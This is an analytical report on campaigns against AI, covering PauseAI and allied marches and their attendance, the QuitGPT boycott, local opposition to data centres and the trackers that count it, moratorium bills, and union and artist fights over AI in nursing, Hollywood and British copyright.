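| 300 (February 2026) | 500 (November 2026) | 11.9 months |

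The count of 60 is a guess at what Transformer meant by "a few dozen". The 150 is based on Miller's statement that PauseAI and Pull The Plug brought equal numbers in February, although he thinks 150 is slightly too low for PauseAI. The 500 in the last row is one reading of Anadolu Ajansı's "hundreds".

The first row also starts from an unusually low point. Valentine Jones, in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, counted around 20 people in Parliament Square, and Miller says that protest was small because he was busy and put far less work into it. His explanation helps explain the low count but weakens the model. If attendance follows organising effort, as Miller says it always has, rising attendance may reflect more staff and volunteers as much as growing public alarm.

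PauseAI's London protests have clearly grown, and most of these comparisons show faster growth than Miller claimed. But the comparisons are too few and too rough to establish a steady rate. Miller has since said he didn't intend seven months as a precise figure.

Some evidence also suggests that growth came in a jump. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes another warning, from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 September, and PauseAI held a rally in Berlin at about the same time. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports another rally, outside a technology conference on 17 September. Foot's *Extinction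 fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years, from a first protest attended by two people, and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". November's turnout may owe more to the events of that fortnight than to a longer-term trend.

San Francisco's turnout is also a problem for the bell-curve model. Attendance fell by nearly half between the March and July marches, while AI kept improving. The two marches had the same organisers and made much the same demand.

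Miller has described a scenario in which a million people march on Westminster. If attendance started at 1,000 in November 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach a million in the autumn of 2032. In his scenario it reaches a million sooner, because an AI catastrophe, serious but short of extinction, alarms millions of people at once. When a reader suggested a 10 per cent chance of such an event, Miller put it at 30 per cent.

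### Who comes, and why so few

The February marchers had little in common besides their opposition to the way companies are developing AI. Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, picture-book authors angry that companies had copied their work, and a computing graduate worried about extinction. Marchers often mentioned the environment. Few of those asked had followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the week's biggest AI story, so the organisers had reached people who don't follow AI policy closely.

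Speakers were just as varied. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI and focused on corporate power. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer heard marchers describe "a loss of control", by which she meant that AI systems were appearing in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked the people there. PauseAI means something different by the phrase, so a survey on whether marchers feared losing control of AI would have counted both groups together.

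Miller observed before the march that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings about working with groups that don't emphasise extinction. The alliance looked looser by the end of the year, when PauseAI UK led the November march and Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another along the same route a fortnight later.

CiudadCCS describes the November marchers, who were asking for a treaty, as mostly young people. For December, Pull The Plug invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, and anyone concerned mainly about extinction would have had to tick "Other". *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a Telugu-language report, describes giant models of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's faces, and marchers worried about jobs and inequality.

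These crowds are much smaller than the number of people who say they are concerned. If "tens of thousands" of sign-ups in September means at least 20,000, the 1,000 people at the November rally equalled at most 5 per cent of that number. Some of the marchers had joined earlier, so the share of new supporters who came was probably lower.

One reason is that worry alone isn't enough to make people turn up. In June, Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to events when asked. That fits the study of Freedom Summer that PauseAI cites, in which ties to other participants mattered more than strength of belief. Thousands of people who fill in a form after a frightening news story don't yet have those ties.

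Another reason is that worried people can easily persuade themselves to wait. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign in Germany. Ten or twelve years ago he thought superintelligence was possible, but at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. Rapid progress in AI changed his mind. Laiba Rehman, who helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation, told Huck that she had put her astrophysics degree on hold. These two cases can't explain why other people don't protest, but they do suggest how much organisers give up.

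Signing an appeal is much easier than attending a rally. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people attended the Brandenburg Gate rally and 153 professors signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement. The group has 15 local branches, so attendance was equivalent to about six people per branch.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign to give up AI tools, has the largest count of any action here. Dada says it has reported millions of public commitments to reduce or stop using them. The figure comes from the campaign itself and counts promises, so a person who intends to use a chatbot a little less counts the same as one who cancels a subscription. Either may have since returned to their old habits. To measure the effect on a company, QuitGPT would need to know how many supporters had been paying customers and how many of those cancelled and did not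 return.

QuitGPT's members also joined the March protest in San Francisco, which drew nearly 200 people in total. Compared with the group's million pledges, that turnout suggests that far fewer people protest than pledge, though the comparison is a little unfair because most of its supporters presumably live elsewhere.

Other campaigners doubt that a boycott could work even if people kept their promises. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer argues that AI companies depend on Pentagon contracts and state investment funds rather than monthly fees, and that most of the big ones have defence deals, so consumers have no clean alternative. She is right that switching chatbots achieves little if the objection is to military work. But she goes too far in saying that none of the companies' power depends on subscriptions, because investors care whether a product is gaining or losing paying users.

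### Threats of violence and the label "anti-tech extremism"

London police reported no arrests by mid-afternoon at the December march. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI was illegal but not violent. More seriously, the group accused one of its own senior members of trying to buy weapons. Reporting him to the authorities was the strongest response it could make. PauseAI UK tries to prevent such cases by shaping its image with measured language, positive pictures and what Miller calls an "absolute commitment to non-violence".

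US security agencies have begun to treat violence against technology companies as a separate category. Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, two academics writing for ZNetwork, quote internal intelligence bulletins that warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" and describe "environmental extremists" as possible threats to data centres. They object to the wider label "anti-tech extremism" because they think it groups together a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn, a novelist suing over copyright and a neighbour worried about water, and lets officials dismiss all three without answering them. They compare the label to "anti-communism", which discredited antiwar activists during the Cold War.

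Hillman and Couldry have a strong argument against lumping the three complaints together, because they need different remedies. They have less evidence that the agencies already treat peaceful critics as extremists, and they cite no case in which an agency acted against a peaceful opponent of AI. A bulletin about violent activity can be a reasonable response to a real threat, but Hillman and Couldry warn that a category written for a few violent people could later be applied to many others.

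Campaigners also group different concerns together. Fournes, of PauseAI, told the February crowd that people concerned about safety, labour, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". That message helps draw a crowd, but it also makes it easier for opponents to describe everyone there as simply against technology.

### Campaigning that headcounts miss

Some of PauseAI UK's most effective work may have involved very few people. It proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, held in December 2025, and Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's draft amendment to a cyber-security bill. A film screening in Parliament drew two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff, fewer people than any protest in the table.

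Much of artists' campaigning happens online, so counts of marchers don't include it. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how the backlash against "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made material) grew from viral posts into coordinated campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control.

Other protests go uncounted because people disagree about whether they are about AI. In July 2025 voice actors in Mexico City demonstrated for limits on voice cloning after a public agency used a dead colleague's voice without permission. This was clearly an AI protest, but a list of pause marches would not include it. The next day the US group Jewish Voice for Peace protested at offices of Palantir, which sells data-analysis systems to armies and immigration police. AI was only one part of the group's complaint about war and deportation.

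All nine actions in the table took place in Britain, the United States or Germany, and most of them concerned frontier AI. PauseAI and its allies announce their protests, issue press releases and publish their own counts, so their protests are easy to find. Pi and colleagues found that people already harmed by an AI system tend to complain or sue instead of protesting. Counting marches therefore tends to overstate how much campaigning concerns loss of control relative to harms such as wrongly refused benefits.

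## Trackers of local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres tend to spend more time at planning meetings than on marches, so the best counts of their campaigns come from firms that track building projects. The most quoted tracker, Data Center Watch, had found 843 opposition groups in 49 US states by mid-2026. It estimated that the groups and their neighbours had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

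Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies. On its website, Data Center Watch has called itself a consulting firm that helps clients judge political risks to large projects, and it sells its full reports. It therefore has a commercial reason to make opposition look important. Campaigners who cite its totals as proof that they are winning have little reason to question the figures.

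### How a tracker finds a group

Data Center Watch counted 142 groups in 24 states opposing data centres in its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025. Exponent (2025) says human analysts and large language models compiled the report. They searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and officials' statements, but only in the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had projects of more than 50 megawatts in planning or development. The count may therefore miss groups in the other 22 states.

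The definition of a group is broad enough to include neighbours with a social-media page and no legal structure, local chapters of the Sierra Club, and people fighting a power plant or transmission line that a data centre would need. Groups count equally whether they want higher taxes on data centres or want none built. Virginia had 42 of the 142 groups, and one coalition there coordinated 41 organisations.

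Later reports found many more groups.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Disclosed value | Groups | States with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $64 billion | 142 | 24 |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | About $100 billion | 188 | 40 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | 396 | 42 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 | 49 |
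| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 | 49 |

The $156 billion figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives $152 billion on the same page. Old numbers stay in circulation. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that there were "now" 188 groups, a count S&P Global had reported alongside figures for the second quarter of 2025. A month later, Fortune (2026) put the number at 833.

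The number of groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose by only ten in the second. Residents may have organised in a burst while state legislatures were sitting, but the count would follow the same pattern if the tracker had widened its search. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* says statewide and national organisations were joining local groups, so some of the new entries may be older organisations that had just taken up the issue.

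The first report supports the claim that opposition crosses party lines. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats. Most big projects are in Republican states, which partly explains the Republican majority. Donald Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing". Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, links to a fact-check in which experts said this was exaggerated.

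### What counts as stopped

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws the project in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition or regulation has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, the tracker reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer proposes a similar project nearby, the tracker counts that as a new project and the old one as still blocked.

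The first report put the value of blocked projects at $18 billion, of which $14 billion was a single proposal by the developer Tract near Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support, so nearly four-fifths of the investment counted as blocked had arguably just moved.

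The delayed column is even looser, since it includes a $3 billion project in Midlothian, Virginia, that the county had already approved by three votes to two. One development, the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, accounted for more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects.

Two other trackers count only cancellations, and their totals differ. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers cancelled about $130 billion of projects between July and September after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the tracker Relae found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the same quarter. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae's total is easy to confuse with the one in Data Center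 Watch's first report, which is coincidentally also $64 billion.

### Who deserves the credit

A cancellation that follows a protest may have had another cause. Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation, economic incentives and the wider market also affect these projects, and that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple. A developer might withdraw because the utility can't connect the site for years, or because it had applied in three counties but meant to build in only one.

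Of the 16 projects in Relae's breakdown, local governments formally refused seven and ended four more by banning data centres through zoning. Officials made a recorded decision in those 11 cases, often after public hearings, so residents' influence is somewhat easier to trace. In the other five, the developer withdrew, and its reasons may never become public.

Trackers can also miss successes. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 after developers approached neighbouring towns, though nobody had applied to build in Harpersville. If a developer now avoids the town, trackers will have no blocked project to record.

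### How residents win

Most data centres need permission from a local council or county board, which gives a few hundred determined voters far more influence than they would have over Congress. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to a $1.5 billion project, and the city removed data centres from its zoning code. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre.

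Residents can also challenge a data centre's tax breaks, water supply and power connections after it has land. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board reopened an agreement that had given Amazon a tax break. Opponents of a project in Fort Worth, Texas, lost the zoning vote and turned to the city's water rules. Opponents of another project, near Alexandria, Virginia, turned to its substation and power lines. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it banned new data centres until 2031.

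Seventeen ballot measures on data centres advanced in the 2026 elections, though Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins office. Online petitions have grown faster than any other form of opposition. Data Center Watch's first report found about 31,000 signatures on 23 petitions since 2022, whereas one petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Most signers cannot live near the site, so the total is better evidence of national feeling than of local organising.

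A vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Fortune's May article describes a community where construction began weeks after residents voted against a project. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have started to fight back, with some success.

### Boxtown and the xAI turbines

One of the best-known disputes, in Boxtown, would hardly count as a blocked or delayed project, because the data centre opened within months. Boxtown is a mostly Black neighbourhood in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War. Heavy industry already operated nearby when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a disused appliance factory into a data centre for its Colossus supercomputer in 2024. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines.

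Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, showed 35 turbines there in spring 2025. None had an air-pollution permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one. The law centre argued that federal law allowed no such exemption and estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

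The main local group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, grew out of a campaign that defeated an oil pipeline through the same part of the city in 2021. Its members already knew one another, the local officials and the lawyers. The NAACP, the national civil-rights organisation, joined them.

The evidence on pollution was mixed. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site were 79 per cent higher than before xAI arrived, though peaks are a poor guide to the average air people breathe over a year. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not include ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Neither result establishes how much harm the turbines did, and residents complained, among other things, about the lack of good measurements.

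In June 2025 the NAACP gave xAI the 60 days' notice required before suing under the Clean Air Act. In July the health department permitted 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions, and xAI removed the others. Campaigners appealed against the permit. By then xAI was planning a second Memphis data centre, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the NAACP began another legal challenge in 2026. The campaign had reduced the number of turbines in Memphis and won some pollution limits there, but Colossus kept running and some of the pollution moved to another town.

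### Moratorium bills

A statewide moratorium makes that sort of move harder. On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would pause certain permits for large data centres for a year, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources.

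Without waiting for the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July pausing state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until officials finish an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order has no fixed deadline (Foley, 2026). *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the order exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions, and that Hochul's office left open the possibility of signing the bill as well.

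The order gave campaigners the pause but not the permanent rules. French (2026), in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*, reported that they were still pressing for legislation two weeks later. On 2 December the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. An executive order is easier to reverse than a law. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the November election, said in June that a statewide moratorium was too broad and that communities should decide case by case.

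Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the grid, along with an audit of projects.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, which would halt construction until Congress passes protections. The bill had not become law by mid-November, but the idea gained new supporters after the midterm elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats made a similar call the following week.

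These politicians may not want the same thing. Hawley earlier co-sponsored a bill that would make data centres supply their own power so that households don't pay for it. Such a law could satisfy many residents and still let AI companies build as much as they like.

### What polls say about living nearby

Most Americans don't want a data centre near them, but the size of the majority varies by poll. Ground News' *Study* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed local construction, and TechRadar's headline gives 59 per cent. An Ipsos survey in late 2025 had found nearly half opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. Opposition may have grown, but comparing questions from different pollsters can't establish that.

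A survey reported by Fortune (2026) in June found that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This is weak evidence that most opponents have no personal stake, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre. If 8 per cent of the whole population did, opponents would be as likely to live near one as anyone else. People fighting a proposed data centre also don't live near one yet, and they are the opponents trackers are most likely to record.

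### Environmental organisations

In much of the country, environmental organisations began opposing data centres after residents did, even though they had offices, lawyers and members long before the AI boom. Virginia was early, with a reform coalition that dates from 2023. It brought together a residents' group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, with the Sierra Club, the Piedmont Environmental Council and the National Parks Conservation Association, according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). National demands came later, as when Food & Water Watch and more than 230 other groups asked Congress in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres.

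They bring staff who can lobby full-time and money for lawsuits, which neighbours with a petition rarely have. They also choose the parts of the problem that fit their existing work. The Sierra Club, for example, concentrates on energy and green space. Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion* applies Carson's advice to be cautious about new technologies, but the harms it lists are strained grids, higher bills, water use and fossil fuels, not loss of control. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* lists other supporters of the federal bill, including the general political campaigns Demand Progress and People Power United. Irreplaceable's partnership with the Sunrise Movement is one of the few formal links between climate campaigners and people who want to stop frontier AI itself.

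### Outside the United States

Data Center Watch began covering opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa only in 2026, so its figures are almost no help in judging which countries have the most campaigning. Some of the clearest results came before the tracker started.

Meta planned a huge data centre in the Dutch farming town of Zeewolde. A local party that opposed it came first in the March 2022 council elections, and Meta dropped the project that summer. The Dutch government had already imposed a nine-month pause on permits for the largest data centres. In Ireland, where data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Irish climate groups had asked for a halt, but the shortage of grid capacity probably mattered more.

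Water has been the main issue in Latin America. The residents' group MOSACAT fought a Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, because of the groundwater it would use during a long drought. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the project's permit. Google later said it would start over with an air-cooled design. In Querétaro, a dry Mexican state with a growing cluster of data centres, residents have also protested over water, but the state government has kept trying to attract the industry.

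Campaigns further up the supply chain are even harder to count. In October 2023 the chipmaker TSMC gave up plans for a factory at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested against losing their land. TSMC's chips go into phones as well as AI servers, so a list of AI campaigns could reasonably include or omit this protest. The same is true of campaigns against copper or lithium mines. Data-centre trackers omit all of these campaigns, although making AI equipment can take land and water from the people involved.

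### Restraining AI or moving buildings

Some campaigners against frontier AI see data-centre opponents as allies who have found a physical way to slow the industry. The value of the cancelled projects makes this plausible. Heatmap puts it at $260 billion or more for the first nine months of 2026, a year in which the biggest technology companies expected to spend over $800 billion on data centres and AI. It also found that about half the projects that met local backlash during the year were cancelled. If companies can't find enough sites with power, they will run fewer chips and may train new models more slowly.

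The two sums aren't directly comparable, though, because a project's value covers several years of building. Companies have shown few signs of slowing. In May 2026 the credit-rating firm Moody's raised its forecast of the largest companies' capital spending, despite a record quarter for blocked and delayed projects. Tract found another site near Buckeye, and xAI found one for its turbines in Mississippi. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium in June in response to a $2 billion Google proposal in Hermantown, but the moratorium could not stop that project because Hermantown is just over the border in Minnesota.

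The evidence so far suggests that local opposition mostly moves data centres elsewhere and makes them more expensive. It has protected particular places, which is what most residents wanted, but a company short of capacity can prioritise training its most advanced models and cut back on other uses. State moratoriums reduce the number of places where companies can build, and a federal moratorium would leave none in the United States. Even a federal moratorium would limit only new construction, so companies could continue to develop frontier AI in their existing data centres or build in countries where opponents have less power.

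## Case studies of workers and artists

Residents can stop a data centre because it needs permission from officials they elect. Workers and artists can instead withhold something an employer or AI company needs: their labour, their consent to being copied, or permission to use their copyrighted work. The table covers five campaigns about jobs and creative work. What each has won depends largely on how easily the employer or company could manage without what was withheld.

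| Campaign | Demand on AI | What members can withhold | Outcome | Protection won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York nurses, 2026 | AI should not replace nurses | Labour | New contracts after a strike | At one hospital, talks if AI reduces staffing, and no compulsory AI that overrides clinical judgement |
| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 and 2026 | Limits on AI scripts and digital copies; pay for AI training | Labour and consent | Two strikes in 2023, none in 2026 | Consent and pay rules for digital copies; notice when studios license work for training |
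| Equity, the British actors' union | Protection against AI use of body scans | Consent | 99 per cent vote to refuse scanning | None from the vote itself |
| British artists and authors | No training on their work without permission | Copyright | Government retreated from its plan | Existing copyright law stayed in place |
| Kenya's Data Labelers Association | Fair treatment of data workers | Labour, which companies can buy elsewhere | Publicity | No known contract |

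### The New York nurses and their first test

About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike on 12 January 2026. Staffing and safety were among the top issues, according to Newsday, and nurses complained of unmanageable patient loads. AI was not the main grievance, but Nancy Hagans, president of the New York State Nurses Association, also wanted a promise that AI would not replace nurses. Robbie Freeman, an executive at Mount Sinai, one of the hospitals involved, told Maher that the hospital wanted AI to support clinical decisions, not make them.

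Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai returned to work on 14 February, and those at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a deal five days later. NYSNA's *Victory* (2026) lists raises of more than 12 per cent over three years, better staffing standards and, for the first time, safeguards against AI. AJMC (2026) reports that the contracts at all three hospital groups included such safeguards.

Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) quotes two of the clauses at Montefiore. Under one, if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet the union to "avoid those impacts", though the clause gives the union no veto. Under the other, the hospital may not require nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override" their reasonable clinical decisions. This helps nurses who still have their jobs but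 does little for those who have lost them.

Montefiore tested the first clause within months. Twelve of its nurses worked in utilisation review, reading patients' charts and making the case for insurers to pay for their care. After the strike they had to start using a tool from Datavant. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, told Prism (2026) that they thought it was meant to clear the backlog. On 28 May the hospital wrote to all 12 to say that their positions would end in 45 days.

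The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) says Montefiore replaced twelve nurses with AI and broke the contract by not meeting with the union first. According to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the tool as a non-clinical program that helps with paperwork. Managers have also said they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the contract's AI clause may not apply. Datavant's website describes the company as an AI platform.

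The nurses filed a formal grievance over the lack of talks. They later filed another because they suspect managers are doing work that Datavant was supposed to take over. If they are right, the software may not be able to do the whole job. That would support their warnings about patient care but make it less clear that AI replaced them.

So far, an older kind of clause has helped the 12 nurses more than the new AI clause has. Montefiore's contract lets displaced staff use their seniority to move into other posts at the hospital, whatever caused the layoff. Some of the nurses are choosing to retire instead. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler asks for a licensed nurse on every final review, which is more specific than either AI clause.

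Other unions have negotiated different terms. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which AFT (2026), a teachers' union, holds up as a model, forbids layoffs that are "a direct result" of using generative AI. That is stronger than a right to talks, though the union would still have to prove that AI caused a layoff, and the university could leave posts empty when people retire. At the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, a group of unions won a 2025 agreement that involves workers from the moment managers identify a problem for AI to solve, according to MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Such a rule would have required a discussion at Montefiore before anyone chose Datavant.

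NYSNA's parent union, National Nurses United, joined October's walkout for an AI freeze and had called in 2024 for a pause on AI in health care. It cited a survey in which 12 per cent of its members said AI had become part of patient handovers between shifts. Of those, 48 per cent said the AI's assessments did not match their own. Those nurses made up about 6 per cent of everyone surveyed, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right.

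### Hollywood after the 2023 strikes

Actors joined Hollywood's striking screenwriters in July 2023 and were on strike for 118 days. The writers won promises that studios would disclose when material given to writers came from AI and would not force them to use AI tools. The actors got their first contract terms on AI, including rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or body.

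Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and this time nobody went on strike. WAND described the actors' talks as "drama-free". Studios may have conceded some points to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes, but the unions also had reasons to be cautious. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was bargaining in a shrinking industry, and its health fund was in trouble. WGA (2026), the union's summary, calls the fund a key focus of the talks. The studios agreed to put $280 million of new money into the fund over four years.

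The writers gained less on AI. They kept their 2023 protections and gained a right to written notice when a studio licenses their work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. According to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026), the guild had wanted guaranteed payment, and studios remain free to use scripts for training. Members still approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

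Hollywood writers did not win payment for AI training partly because studios normally own the copyright in the scripts they commission. Writers can refuse to write new scripts, but they have no right to refuse permission for training on those they have already written. To win payment, they would have had to threaten a strike at a time when they also needed the studios to rescue their health fund.

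Actors were in a stronger position because a replica of a living person generally requires that person's consent. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won several changes, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes in detail.

| Use of AI | Earlier rule | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Protection not explicit | Same protection as a scanned replica |
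| Replica that the actor supplies | Fee open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum rate, plus payments for reuse where a live actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
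| Wholly artificial performer in a human role | Notice to the union, then bargaining | The artificial performer must also bring "significant additional value" |

The strike rule protects the union's bargaining power, because a walkout would put much less pressure on a studio that could keep filming with digital copies of the strikers.

The rule on artificial performers is harder to assess. It responds to characters such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" that caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides did not define "significant additional value", though a producer must show an advantage over both a real actor and a replica of that actor. If the two sides disagree about what the phrase means, an arbitrator will have to decide.

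The contract also lets the union seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned. Suppose, with invented figures, that an actor costs $10,000, an artificial performer costs $2,000, and the union would win half of all disputes. If damages were capped at the lost wages, breaking the rule would cost a producer $7,000 on average, still less than hiring the actor. Hiring would be cheaper only if damages exceeded $16,000, which the clause permits but doesn't guarantee.

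Actors got much the same terms on AI training as writers did. Producers must notify the union when an unaffiliated company pays them to license performances for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. A studio that trained a model for its own use would apparently not have to notify the union.

Of the actors who voted, 91.42 per cent approved the contract, but only 19.25 per cent of those eligible voted. The studios' association congratulated the union and said the deals showed what "practical solutions" could achieve.

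### Refusing to be scanned

British actors have tried to use consent more directly. Their union, Equity, asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, and 99 per cent said yes, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to AI's critics. The members feared that producers would use the scans for AI.

Equity's ballot was indicative, meaning that it tested opinion without committing any actor to refuse. British unions need a formal postal ballot before they can lawfully call industrial action, but Equity could use the vote to warn producers of trouble. A near-unanimous result helps in negotiations because it makes a later strike vote look winnable. But refusing is harder for an unknown actor on a first job than for a star, and the ballot alone does not protect that actor from losing the part.

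Refusing to be scanned may also become less effective as technology improves. SAG-AFTRA wanted its rule on replicas made without a scan because producers can now build a replica from footage shot for the film itself. Actors can't prevent that without refusing to be filmed, which would mean turning down the job. Equity will therefore probably need contract terms that cover every kind of replica.

### The British copyright campaign

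In Britain, artists campaigned against a government proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. They objected that they would have to police the use of their own work, and that opting out would not address past copying. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 97 per cent of responses to a public consultation rejected the plan, and that ministers backed away from it in early 2026.

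People choose whether to answer a consultation, and those with a living at stake are the most likely to do so, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't measure public opinion. It does show how well creative workers had organised, and it made the plan hard to present as a compromise. To keep up the pressure, authors displayed a book called *Don't Steal This Book* at the London Book Fair. The Society of Authors, Equity and three other bodies, representing musicians, illustrators and photographers, also published a joint report on AI's effects on their members, calling for new regulations.

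The newsletter calls the government's retreat a victory for the artists. It was a defensive victory. Artists kept a right they already had, but they did not gain payment for past training or a new way to find out whose work a company had used.

Copyright is also worth more to an owner who can afford to enforce it. The Chinese company ByteDance agreed to limit the use of its video generator, Seedance 2.0, after Disney threatened legal action. A freelance illustrator has similar rights in principle but would struggle to pay for a lawsuit. That is one reason individual artists campaigned together for a rule that would apply to everyone.

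### The database, and the campaigns that failed

Helena Wright and Rafael Grohmann, of the University of Toronto, run a database of strikes, protests and other campaigns over AI by cultural workers. Grohmann writes in *Tracker, AI & Worker Mobilization in Arts, Culture and Media* that it covers 107 unions, associations, collectives and coalitions in more than 25 countries. They include groups of voice actors in Brazil and Chile, screenwriters in India and musicians in South Korea, so this kind of campaigning is much less confined to Britain and the United States than marches for a pause are.

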